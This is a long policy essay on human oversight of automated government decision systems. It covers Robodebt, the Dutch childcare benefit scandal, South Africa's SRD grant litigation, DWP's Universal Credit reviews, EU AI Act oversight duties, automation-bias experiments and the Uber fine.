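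Australian benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures usually covered a longer period. If a person did not respond or could not find old payslips, the software divided the tax figure evenly between the fortnights and calculated a debt as if the person had earned that amount in each one.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year without claiming benefits, then lose the job and claim for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software averages the year's A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight. It therefore counts A$500 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total, although the student owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and many benefit claimants move in and out of work.

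Before the scheme, officials investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. The government saved the officials' time by shifting this work to the people it suspected. Officials had handled about 20,000 investigations a year, and the automated scheme started about that many each week at its peak.

Any official who understood the fortnightly rule could have seen what was wrong with the student's debt, but most debts were never checked by an official. Adding reviewers would not have been enough, because officials who did handle cases were also allowed to use averaging when they had no payslips. A careful official who followed those instructions would have confirmed the student's debt.

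Appeals exposed the error but did not stop it. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings, the tribunal did not publish them, and the scheme continued for more than two years. People who did not appeal kept paying, even though others with identical claims against them might escape their debts by appealing.

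The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from roughly 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission also found that government lawyers had warned about the averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

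Robodebt removed officials' review of debts. The remedy has to restore that review, let officials refuse to claim a debt when there isn't evidence for each fortnight, and make the agency stop using a method once a tribunal finds it unlawful. Where a rule is wrong for everyone, a lawyer who can halt it before launch will prevent far more harm than thousands of officials checking individual debts.

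### Officials who could not see the error

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and later checked whether parents had been entitled to it. From 2013, it used a machine-learning model to select applications for closer examination. For several years, the model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch national. An official examined by hand the applications that the model scored as high-risk, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials received no information about why an application had a high score.

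Withholding a score from an official can be sensible if the official also sees enough ordinary cases to make no assumption about the next one, as DWP intends with its control group for Universal Credit advances. But if officials know that every file in the queue is there because of suspicion, withholding the reason leaves them suspicious and unable to question whether the suspicion is justified.

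As with DWP's advances model, someone could detect a pattern in the selection of foreign nationals only by looking across many files. The Dutch data protection authority did this and ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

Under the repayment rules, a small error could ruin a family even when officials had identified it correctly. Suppose a parent had childcare costs of €12,000, received €9,000 in benefit and was supposed to pay the other €3,000, but could prove paying only €2,500. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit to 75% of €11,500, or €8,625, and reclaim €375. The tax authority often reclaimed the full €9,000.

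For years, the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach. In October 2019, it ruled that the tax authority could take proportion into account. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, politicians and judges had all contributed to violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. The tax authority had wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many for tens of thousands of euros.

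The model was only one part of the scandal. Staff also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and treated many as fraudsters on little evidence. These were human judgements, and giving staff more freedom to make them might have made some families' treatment worse. The remedies were to remove nationality from the model, to have someone outside the fraud teams check whom they selected, and to make repayments proportionate to the error.

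### An appeal without new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant combined automated refusals with appeals that could not correct them. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for people with no income during the pandemic, and about 8 million people now receive it. People had to apply online, and the social security agency, SASSA, then compared their details with government records, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checked how much money had gone into their bank accounts.

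The system refused the grant for any month in which an applicant's deposits exceeded R624, whether the money was a wage, a loan or something the applicant was holding for a relative. Under rules from 2022, the bank check took priority if it conflicted with the government databases. Applicants could appeal to a tribunal appointed by the minister, but they could not submit evidence that SASSA did not already have, so someone refused because of a loan could not produce the loan agreement.

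The tribunal had the authority to overturn a refusal, as guidance on meaningful oversight requires, but it lacked the information to use that authority well. The situation in Allegheny was nearly the opposite, because staff there could consult correct records that the software had misread.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research group, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. They cited a 2021 report whose estimates suggested that outdated unemployment records caused SASSA to reject about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. The judge noted that both sides agreed the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly, and SASSA had called the bank check a "blunt instrument".

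In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria declared the rules authorising the database and bank checks unconstitutional. He accepted that a scheme this large needs protection against fraud, but held that the checks excluded people who were entitled to the grant and that the government used them to limit its spending. In his view, the fully automated bank check violated the constitutional rights to equality and social security.

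His order dealt with several points at which the process failed:

- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, so a single gift or loan does not count.
- "Financial support" means regular money that the applicant has a legal right to receive.
- People can apply at SASSA's offices as well as online.
- Appellants can submit new evidence, which the government had already conceded was necessary.

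Twala did not order SASSA to have an official review every application. He also thought a better appeal would not make up for the online application, because applicants would have to wait too long for it. His ruling resembles the proposal's second rule because he struck down checks that could not separate eligible from ineligible people, instead of relying on someone to correct their errors later. But he based this on social rights, not on a legal requirement for meaningful oversight. In *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley concludes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring to ensure they comply with the constitution.

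The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude applicants but argued that those applicants could appeal and have their information corrected. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that Herman van Eeden, representing the social development department and SASSA, told the court that about 15 million people were on the system. He argued that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis".

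This is a serious objection to having officials check every applicant every month. Reviewing only the refusals would still leave millions of cases, because only about 8.5 million of those 15 million people receive the grant. But the objection does not apply to most of what the High Court ordered. SASSA could apply a better definition of income without having an official review each case, and Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, argued that in-person applications would be an extra option for the minority who cannot apply online. SASSA could also let applicants explain a deposit before it refuses them, and have officials review only the explanations that need checking.

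The Treasury's main objection was that expanding the grant as the campaigners wanted could, by its estimate, cost R93–139 billion a year, depending on how far the payment and the income threshold rose. Brickhill replied that a government that wants fewer recipients should openly change who qualifies. His argument also applies to oversight, because reviewers who correct wrongful refusals will push an agency over budget if the budget depends on those refusals.

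The court had still not ruled on 25 November 2026. Damons (2026) reported that day, in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, that the Treasury had insisted on waiting for the judgment before a planned permanent basic income policy could go further. The government has extended the existing grant until March 2028, and SASSA still checks recipients' bank accounts every month.

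### A live test on Universal Credit

Britain's DWP is testing a less drastic use of software. Its model, reported by International Business Times UK in November 2026, selects Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. In an answer to UK Parliament a month earlier, the department listed these reviews among its measures against fraud and error, along with up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff.

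In some ways, the arrangement resembles Allegheny's more than South Africa's. Staff can ask a claimant for bank statements and an explanation of a deposit, so they can learn facts that the model did not have and a mistaken selection need not lead to a mistaken decision. The claimant still has to produce the evidence and may find the review stressful even if it ends well. A claimant who does not respond in time can lose payments they are entitled to.

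Like the Dutch officials, the staff cannot tell from individual claims whether the model selects one group too often. DWP has promised to examine this separately. The Stack reported on a parliamentary hearing about the department's earlier work with such models. Senior official Neil Couling said there that analysts from outside the teams running the systems would oversee the bias analyses. The department would then publish what it could in its annual accounts. Its top official, Peter Schofield, warned that publishing too much could help fraudsters.

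Independent analysis is the right remedy for errors that no caseworker can see, but how much analysts can learn will depend on the design of the test. With a control group like the one for advances, DWP could measure how much better the model is than chance and what kinds of incorrect claims it misses. It could also compare how often honest people in different groups face a review. To measure the burden on them fairly, it would need to record how long each review took and whether a payment stopped, including in cases that staff eventually cleared.

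## Requirements on models and interfaces

Allegheny's call screeners could look up the original records and had time to read them. The EU's AI Act tries to secure such conditions. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a software company might be the provider of a fraud model and a benefit agency its deployer. An agency that builds its own model is both.

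### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Article 14 of the Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The system must enable its overseers to do five things, each of which also depends on the workplace.

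| What overseers must be able to do | What the provider can build | What the deployer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Descriptions of known weaknesses, warning signs on screen | Training and time to monitor |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings, screens that do not encourage quick acceptance | Targets that do not reward quick acceptance |
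| Interpret the output correctly | Clear scales and explanations | Practice in reading scores |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to enter a different decision | Authority to use it |
| Interrupt the system | A stop button or similar procedure | Another way to handle cases |

These five duties legally bind the provider, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case.

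The duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it requires only awareness of the bias, which can persist even in trained reviewers. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The duty is also hard to enforce because an inspector can see whether a screen carries a warning, but not whether a caseworker still has it in mind after six hours of processing claims. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for effective oversight or for how well overseers must understand a system's limits.

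A stop button is useful for software that issues decisions automatically, but it does not help a judge reading a single score. A caseworker who finds one wrong debt has little reason to halt a national scheme, so the power to stop a system should belong to someone who sees results across many cases.

For remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In the earlier example, officers accepted 40 of 80 false matches. A second check by equally skilled officers whose mistakes were unrelated would cut the 40 to 20, but if the same resemblance misled both sets of officers, the second check might remove none. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate.

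None of these duties applies yet to a benefit agency or a police force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in welfare and policing. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use by the 2027 date, unless the design changes significantly. The same law requires organisations to support their staff's "AI literacy" but not to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained. The Commission has the task of writing guidelines on how to apply both articles, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced its own guideline on Article 14.

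### Simple models and explanations

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points system. Suppose a bail score adds two points for any missed court date, and the judge learns that the defendant missed his because he was in hospital. The judge can subtract the two points to see what the score would have been. If the model combines hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow, the judge has to guess how much the missed date mattered.

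The EDPS sees clear advantages in interpretable models when reviewers have no natural way to judge an output, as with credit scores. It adds that more complex models are often more accurate. An agency may therefore have to accept more errors to use a model its staff can understand.

Simple rules may not help staff catch more errors. The bail tool in the mid-Atlantic city was a simple points system, yet most judges did worse than the algorithm. Simple rules may help most before a system goes into use. For example, Robodebt's averaging was ordinary arithmetic, and government lawyers had warned about it before the scheme began.

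If a model is too complex to follow, the provider can add explanations. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, for example that a large deposit raised a claimant's fraud score. A global explanation describes how much weight the model usually gives to each fact. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as the deposit being £300 smaller. All of these can describe the model accurately even when it is wrong about the claimant, for example if the deposit was a loan.

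Research on whether explanations help is mixed. The EDPS cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. It also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations can increase overreliance.

Explanations may work better when they lead the reviewer to evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing debt cases in which the creditor can win because the debtor has not responded. Reviewers judged whether each case met a list of requirements, and the tool gave them its own assessments with supporting citations. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, or 6%, which implies an increase from about 88% to about 94%. They also spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the creditor wrote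 off the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

These figures compare people with and without the tool, so they do not measure how often reviewers caught the tool's mistakes. The task also suits this kind of help because a document can confirm an address or a balance, but not a prediction that a defendant will miss court.

### Explanation and feedback in a dot-counting experiment

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, compared explanations with feedback on past outcomes. Walter later drew on the results in his proposal for oversight tests. The researchers asked 1,263 online participants to estimate the number of dots in 16 images, each with 942 to 3,084 dots. Participants had a minute to guess, which was too short to count the dots. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. They earned more the closer both guesses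 were to the true number.

The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edges of the image and scaled up the result. Because the dots were denser in the middle, its estimates were consistently too low. Some participants saw the patches and read how the algorithm worked. Some learned the true number after every round, some received both kinds of help, and the rest received neither.

Biermann (2024), in *Of Discussions, Beliefs, and Algorithms*, gives the full figures in a later version of the study. If *t* is the true number of dots and *g* is the revised guess, the error is

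|ln *t* − ln *g*|

averaged over rounds and participants. An error of 0.69 means that a guess was wrong by a factor of two. The last column applies the same measure to the gap between the revised guess and the algorithm's estimate.

| Help | Participants | Average error | As a factor | Distance from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 0.897 | 2.5 | 0.426 |
| Explanation | 314 | 1.258 | 3.5 | 0.842 |
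| Feedback | 312 | 0.479 | 1.6 | 0.711 |
| Both | 313 | 0.792 | 2.2 | 0.969 |

The explanation led participants to rely less on the algorithm, which suggests that many had noticed the bias, but their guesses did not improve. Walter concludes that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. Likewise, a caseworker may learn that a model underestimates rents in one town, and rightly distrust its figure for a claimant there, but still not know what the claimant pays.

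It is less certain that the explanation did harm. The 2022 paper reported that it "remarkably decreases" performance. The later version found that participants who had read the explanation were more likely to enter absurdly low guesses, including zero. When Biermann excluded guesses below 100, the harm shrank considerably and was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). He concludes that explanation does not improve performance and may worsen it.

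Feedback cut the average error by almost half, but it may have done so by helping people estimate the dots themselves rather than by helping them judge the algorithm. Someone who has just learned that the last picture contained 2,000 dots has a good starting point for the next one and hardly needs the algorithm. The experiment cannot separate these effects because no group received feedback without advice. Participants who received both kinds of help did no better, within statistical error, than those who received neither. An agency that adds every available aid to a screen may therefore lose the benefit of the useful ones.

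Another 302 participants received both kinds of help while the images alternated between those that suited the algorithm and those that did not. They followed the algorithm's estimates more closely when the estimates were good. Earlier research had found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Biermann thinks his participants kept using it selectively because they could see why it failed on some images.

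The 2024 version uses the same 1,263 people for the main comparison, so it is not an independent replication. Green and Chen's earlier test of feedback was less encouraging, since participants still failed to match their reliance on the score to its accuracy. One reason may be that a dot count is either right or wrong, whereas a defendant with a 30% risk of missing court will usually turn up. A judge would need to see the outcomes for many such defendants to learn whether 30% was a good estimate.

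*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 experiments on people and AI, only 6 of which told participants how their decisions had turned out. It argues that the research may have produced pessimistic results partly because participants could not learn. That is plausible, but many officials also lack this feedback.

Feedback can also mislead when it comes from an agency's own records. Suppose a caseworker refuses 100 claims and 40 of the refusals are wrong. If one in five of the wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, the caseworker hears of eight mistakes and concludes that 92% of the refusals were right, when only 60% were. To give accurate feedback, the agency would have to reinvestigate a random sample of refusals, including unchallenged ones. Walter considers feedback, which Article 14 does not mention, most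 promising where the algorithm, the task, the source of the data and the reviewer all stay the same.

### Judging before seeing the score

An agency can ask officials to record their own decision before the software displays its output, and then let them change it. EDPS notes that radiologists sometimes work this way and that it can help reduce automation bias. The agency can also compare each official's first and final decisions with the correct answers to see when the software's output led the official to fix a mistake and when it led the official to make one.

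The dot experiment suggests that guessing first gives limited protection. Every participant did so, yet those who received no explanation or feedback still moved towards the algorithm's biased estimate, on average, in all 16 rounds. By the second round, even their initial guesses clustered around the algorithm's first-round estimate. Caseworkers who have read thousands of scores may similarly have learned to anticipate them, so that their first judgement is no longer fully independent. The experiment cannot show whether people would follow the algorithm even more closely if they saw its advice before guessing, because no participant did.

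A judge could easily write down a decision before opening the risk report. An official whose queue contains only flagged claims would find it harder to decide before knowing the software's result, because they know the software flagged every file they receive. DWP deals with this by mixing in requests that the model did not select.

### Uncertain cases

A score can look more precise than the evidence behind it. Suppose 6 of 20 comparable defendants missed court in the past. The best single estimate of the risk is 30%, but with so few cases the statistical range is about 15% to 50%. If 600 of 2,000 had missed court, the estimate would still be 30%, but the range would be about 28% to 32%. Displaying the range lets the judge see how precise the estimate is, but not whether this particular defendant is safer or riskier than the others.

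The range also cannot reveal a fault that the software does not detect. When Allegheny's software read a family's history as zeros, nothing in the model's input showed that data was missing, so the model could have given a narrow range around the wrong score.

The software can also decide the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to people. Suppose it decides 9,000 of 10,000 claims itself and gets 2% of them wrong, while its provisional answers are wrong in 40% of the other 1,000. Even if reviewers corrected all 400 errors in the referred claims, 180 errors would remain in the claims that no person reviewed.

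Real reviewers do worse on the referred cases than this example assumes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so its confidence helped identify the cases that needed a person. When the model was right, seeing its top two answers made participants much more accurate than they were unaided. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they adopted its incorrect answers more often than not, even though showing two answers signals doubt. In referred cases, an agency would probably do better to withhold the software's answer until the reviewer has decided.

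The agency would also need to check some of the decisions the system makes with high confidence. The EDPS recommends sampling across different groups of people, and sampling more where the risk is high or confidence is low. This helps the agency find faults, but sampled decisions have usually taken effect already, and a claimant outside the sample is not helped until someone fixes the system.

### Testing people and software together

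These results vary so much with the task that an agency cannot rely on published experiments to choose an interface. It has to test its own reviewers with its own software. But many existing rules require tests of the software alone, as the legal scholar Talia Gillis points out in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), a blog post for the European Corporate Governance Institute. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases, but its bias tests cover only the system's outputs.

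Testing the software alone can lead to the wrong design. Gillis and two colleagues showed with a formal model that removing a protected characteristic from an algorithm can increase inequality when a biased person makes the final decision. For example, officials who wrongly believe that foreign nationals commit more fraud might accept a score that takes nationality into account, but raise foreign nationals' scores if they know that it doesn't. Using nationality may still be unlawful, as it was in the Dutch benefits case. If the agency can't use it, the agency would need to find out what its officials do with the score.

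As a basic test, Walter proposes comparing outcomes under human oversight with what they would have been without it. An agency can take old cases with known answers, record what the software would have decided, and give the same cases to reviewers. A group working without the software should also decide the cases, as a second comparison.

The first trials can use laypeople, who are cheap to recruit and can show whether a scale is confusing or a warning goes unnoticed. These trials help designers choose between screens but are weak evidence of how well caseworkers will do. Practitioners should then take the test with complete files, normal time limits and their usual supervisors, because a reviewer who catches errors in a quiet room with an hour per file may catch none on a busy day.

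Practitioners can also help design the screens. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to regrade every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted a clear description of their role and a chance to discuss cases with colleagues. The workshops ended with paper mock-ups, so a further trial would be needed to show that such a screen helps people catch more errors.

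A test can make human review look more effective than it is if the outputs are wrong more often than in normal use. Suppose half of the outputs in a trial are wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly change 10% of the right ones. In 1,000 cases, the number of right decisions rises from 500 to 750. If the software is right 95% of the time in normal use, the same reviewers correct 30 of its 50 errors but wrongly change 95 of its 950 right answers, so the number of right decisions falls from 950 to 885. Reviewers may also be more alert in a trial full of errors than in a job where errors are rare. At least the last trial should therefore use a realistic error rate, even though it will need many more cases to include enough errors.

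Old cases are less useful for testing bail tools, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. A court could instead begin with a randomised trial like the one in Dane County. A benefit agency could run a similar trial and keep paying claimants until a person confirms any refusal.

Monitoring has to continue after launch, because reviewers may become complacent and the software or the claimants may change. EDPS describes airport X-ray software that inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. A benefit agency could similarly add invented claims with known errors to the queue, as long as none leads to a payment. It should also reinvestigate a random sample of real decisions, since invented claims test only for kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

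Agreement rates are easier to collect but, like override rates, mean little without evidence of which outputs were wrong. An external audit that EDPS cites found that Spanish police followed the risk ratings of VioGén, a tool for assessing domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Deployers covered by Article 26 must keep the system's logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An appeal or criminal trial can easily take longer, so an agency that deletes its logs after six months could lose the records it needs to evaluate its reviewers.

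### Facts, time and authority

Most of the measures that EDPS recommends for agencies have little to do with the screen. Its technical measures are explainable decisions and a clear interface that does not overload the reviewer or nudge them towards accepting the output, for example through its colours. Its organisational measures are:

- stable contracts, fair pay and healthy working hours;
- enough time for each review;
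- treating oversight as an important safeguard, so that staff can override without fearing the consequences;
- examining the whole system when something fails, instead of blaming the reviewer;
- training in how the system works, how it fails, what tools reviewers have and what they are supposed to achieve.

Training should include real examples of wrong outputs, because direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias in research cited by the EDPS. Reviewers also need to know which errors matter most. A caseworker told only to "check for mistakes" has no guidance on whether to worry more about paying a fraudster or cutting off an honest family.

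An interface can show only information the agency already has. If the only proof that a deposit was a loan is a letter the claimant has at home, the reviewer must be able to request it and delay the decision until it arrives. A better interface would not have let South Africa's grant tribunal correct its refusals while the rules prevented applicants from sending new evidence.

Reviewing 20,000 cases a month at 15 minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or about 36 full-time staff working 140 hours a month. At two minutes each, five staff are enough. A good screen can save time by putting the relevant documents side by side, but it cannot shorten a phone call to an employer. The agency should therefore consider the cost of proper review when deciding whether to use the software, regardless of who has to prove that the oversight works.

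Officials' authority to override a system depends on how managers respond when they use it. Clerks in Poland's job centres could reject a profile but rarely did, partly because they feared trouble from their supervisors. The interface can add to this pressure if it requires a written justification only for overrides, since agreeing is then quicker. Asking for a short reason either way removes that difference, but managers can still hold overrides against caseworkers at the end of the year.

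## Incentives for real or nominal oversight

Careful review costs an agency money and rarely brings any in. In the earlier example, reviewing 20,000 cases a month took 36 staff at 15 minutes per case, but only five at two minutes. If each employee costs £40,000 a year, the longer reviews cost about £1.24 million a year more. They mainly help claimants whose cases the software got wrong, and every wrongful refusal that a reviewer corrects gives the agency another payment to make.

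### The "solely" loophole

A law that restricts only decisions made "solely" by software makes cheap review even more attractive to an agency. The agency can keep the same software, add a reviewer, and argue that the restriction no longer applies. Two minutes of review per case is enough to support that argument, so the agency gains nothing by paying for 15. Green makes this objection to the "solely" laws he surveys, arguing that a superficial human role can exempt a decision from the rule without improving it.

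European guidance and the British Act try to close the loophole by requiring human involvement to be meaningful. But the agency is the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet that requirement. A claimant who doubts the agency's judgment would need staffing figures, review times and override logs to check it, and only the agency has them.

Let *d* be the extra yearly cost of careful review, *p* the chance in any year that a regulator or court discovers that the review is nominal, and *F* what the agency then loses. An agency that cared only about money would pay for careful review only if

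*pF* > *d*

With *d* at £1.24 million and *p* at 5%, *F* must exceed £24.8 million. Britain's data protection regulator can fine a body with no commercial turnover at most £17.5 million.

Agencies also care about doing their job well and avoiding scandal. But a scandal can come years after the decisions that caused it. The Dutch childcare affair brought down a government more than seven years after the tax authority began using its model, and by then the managers who chose the model may have moved to other jobs.

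A law can discourage nominal oversight by making it more likely to be discovered or by increasing the consequences for the agency when it is. It can also ensure that the agency gains nothing from appointing a nominal reviewer.

### Who takes the blame

A nominal reviewer can also protect the agency by taking the blame when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), compares a person in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person has little control over the system, but blaming them for its failure protects the system and the organisations behind it.

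One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. Many accounts blamed the pilots, although the automation had helped create the conditions for their mistake.

Green sees the same shift of responsibility in government. He argues that requiring human oversight gives the public false confidence in flawed algorithms. When an algorithm fails, agency leaders and suppliers can then blame front-line staff. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, for example, the companies and the police chief blamed the investigators rather than the decision to use such an inaccurate system.

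Some reviewers do deserve blame. The Detroit detective, for example, could have looked for other evidence before the arrest. The fairest rule is probably to hold people responsible for what they could control. A caseworker who has half an hour and the complete file can fairly be blamed for never opening it. If the caseworker has only two minutes, the manager who set that limit should be responsible for anything the caseworker missed for lack of time.

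Fear of blame also affects how reviewers decide, because officials can point to the software's recommendation if they wrongly follow it but have no such excuse if they wrongly override it. Albright argues that Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the state recommended leniency because they could point to the recommendation if a decision proved wrong.

Suppose an official is 60% sure that a system's output is wrong, and expects twice as much blame for a mistaken override as for mistaken agreement. The expected blame is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for agreeing, so it is safer for the official to approve a decision that is probably wrong. An agency can therefore pay for 15 minutes of review per case and still get only nominal oversight.

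### High-risk status under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so agencies and suppliers have a reason to avoid that classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), adding a reviewer would not help them avoid it, because human involvement "has no effect on the classification", which depends on what the system is for.

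A provider can still claim an exemption for a system that does one of four limited jobs:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improving work that a person has already finished;
- detecting departures from past patterns of decisions;
- preparing for an assessment.

How people use a system's output can help show that it does one of these jobs, but the provider cannot obtain an exemption for the system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". For example, a program that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions could count as preparatory, but one that recommends refusing the claim could not, even if the officer makes the final decision.

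Systems that profile people can never qualify for the exemption, which would exclude most risk scores about individuals. The Commission would also assess connected programs together, so a supplier could not split a scoring system into parts that each look harmless.

The easiest way left to avoid the label is to misdescribe the system's purpose. The provider assesses the system itself, so an agency that builds its own model would be judging its own system. The provider has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule the assessment, and can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

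Switching from specialised software to a general-purpose chatbot for assessing claims would probably not help an agency either. Data Protection Report (2026) points out that an organisation using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, which are heavier than a deployer's.

The draft guidelines remove the advantage of appointing a nominal reviewer only at the classification stage. Once a system is classified as high-risk, the agency can still appoint reviewers who approve everything, unless someone checks. The Act also covers only AI systems, so simple arithmetic like Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to AI systems.

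The guidelines do not appear to be final yet. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a page on its AI Act help site, describes the text as a draft that was open for comment until 23 July. The Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The final guidelines will not be binding law, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

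The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national bodies that will supervise the rules. By late October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the official standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

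The later deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use also gives agencies a reason to deploy early. An agency that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 can have almost three years to comply, while one that starts in January 2028 must comply immediately. The first agency then has a reason to leave the model's design unchanged, because a significant change would make the duties apply sooner.

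### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the existing rules on solely automated decisions. The violations occurred between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed the accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while they were locked out, and the company had not told them enough about the automated decisions.

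The signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Dutch regulator found that no person reviewed the decisions before they took effect. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

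Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The European Data Protection Board reports that the company has stopped the violations.

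The regulator treated even a temporary suspension as a decision with significant effects, because it cut off a driver's income. That reasoning could help people who claim benefits, since suspending their benefits also cuts off their income, and they may have no other.

The fine is an imperfect deterrent to nominal oversight because it punishes a company for having no reviewer, so another company might respond by hiring the cheapest one available. The Dutch regulator probably would not accept this. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the regulator, in draft guidance of March 2025, wanted reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. But the Uber decision did not test that standard, because the regulator found no reviewers to assess.

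A benefit agency also cannot be fined this much. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, which for Uber would have been about €1.78 billion. An agency has no turnover, so the limit is €20 million, and each member state decides whether its regulator can fine public bodies at all. In 2021, the Dutch regulator fined the country's tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data in the childcare benefit affair. Uber's fine is 300 times as large. Taxpayers also paid the tax authority's fine, while Uber's owners bear the cost of the company's.

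Unlike Uber, a government can also change the rules that apply to its own agencies. Article 22 allows a national law to authorise solely automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

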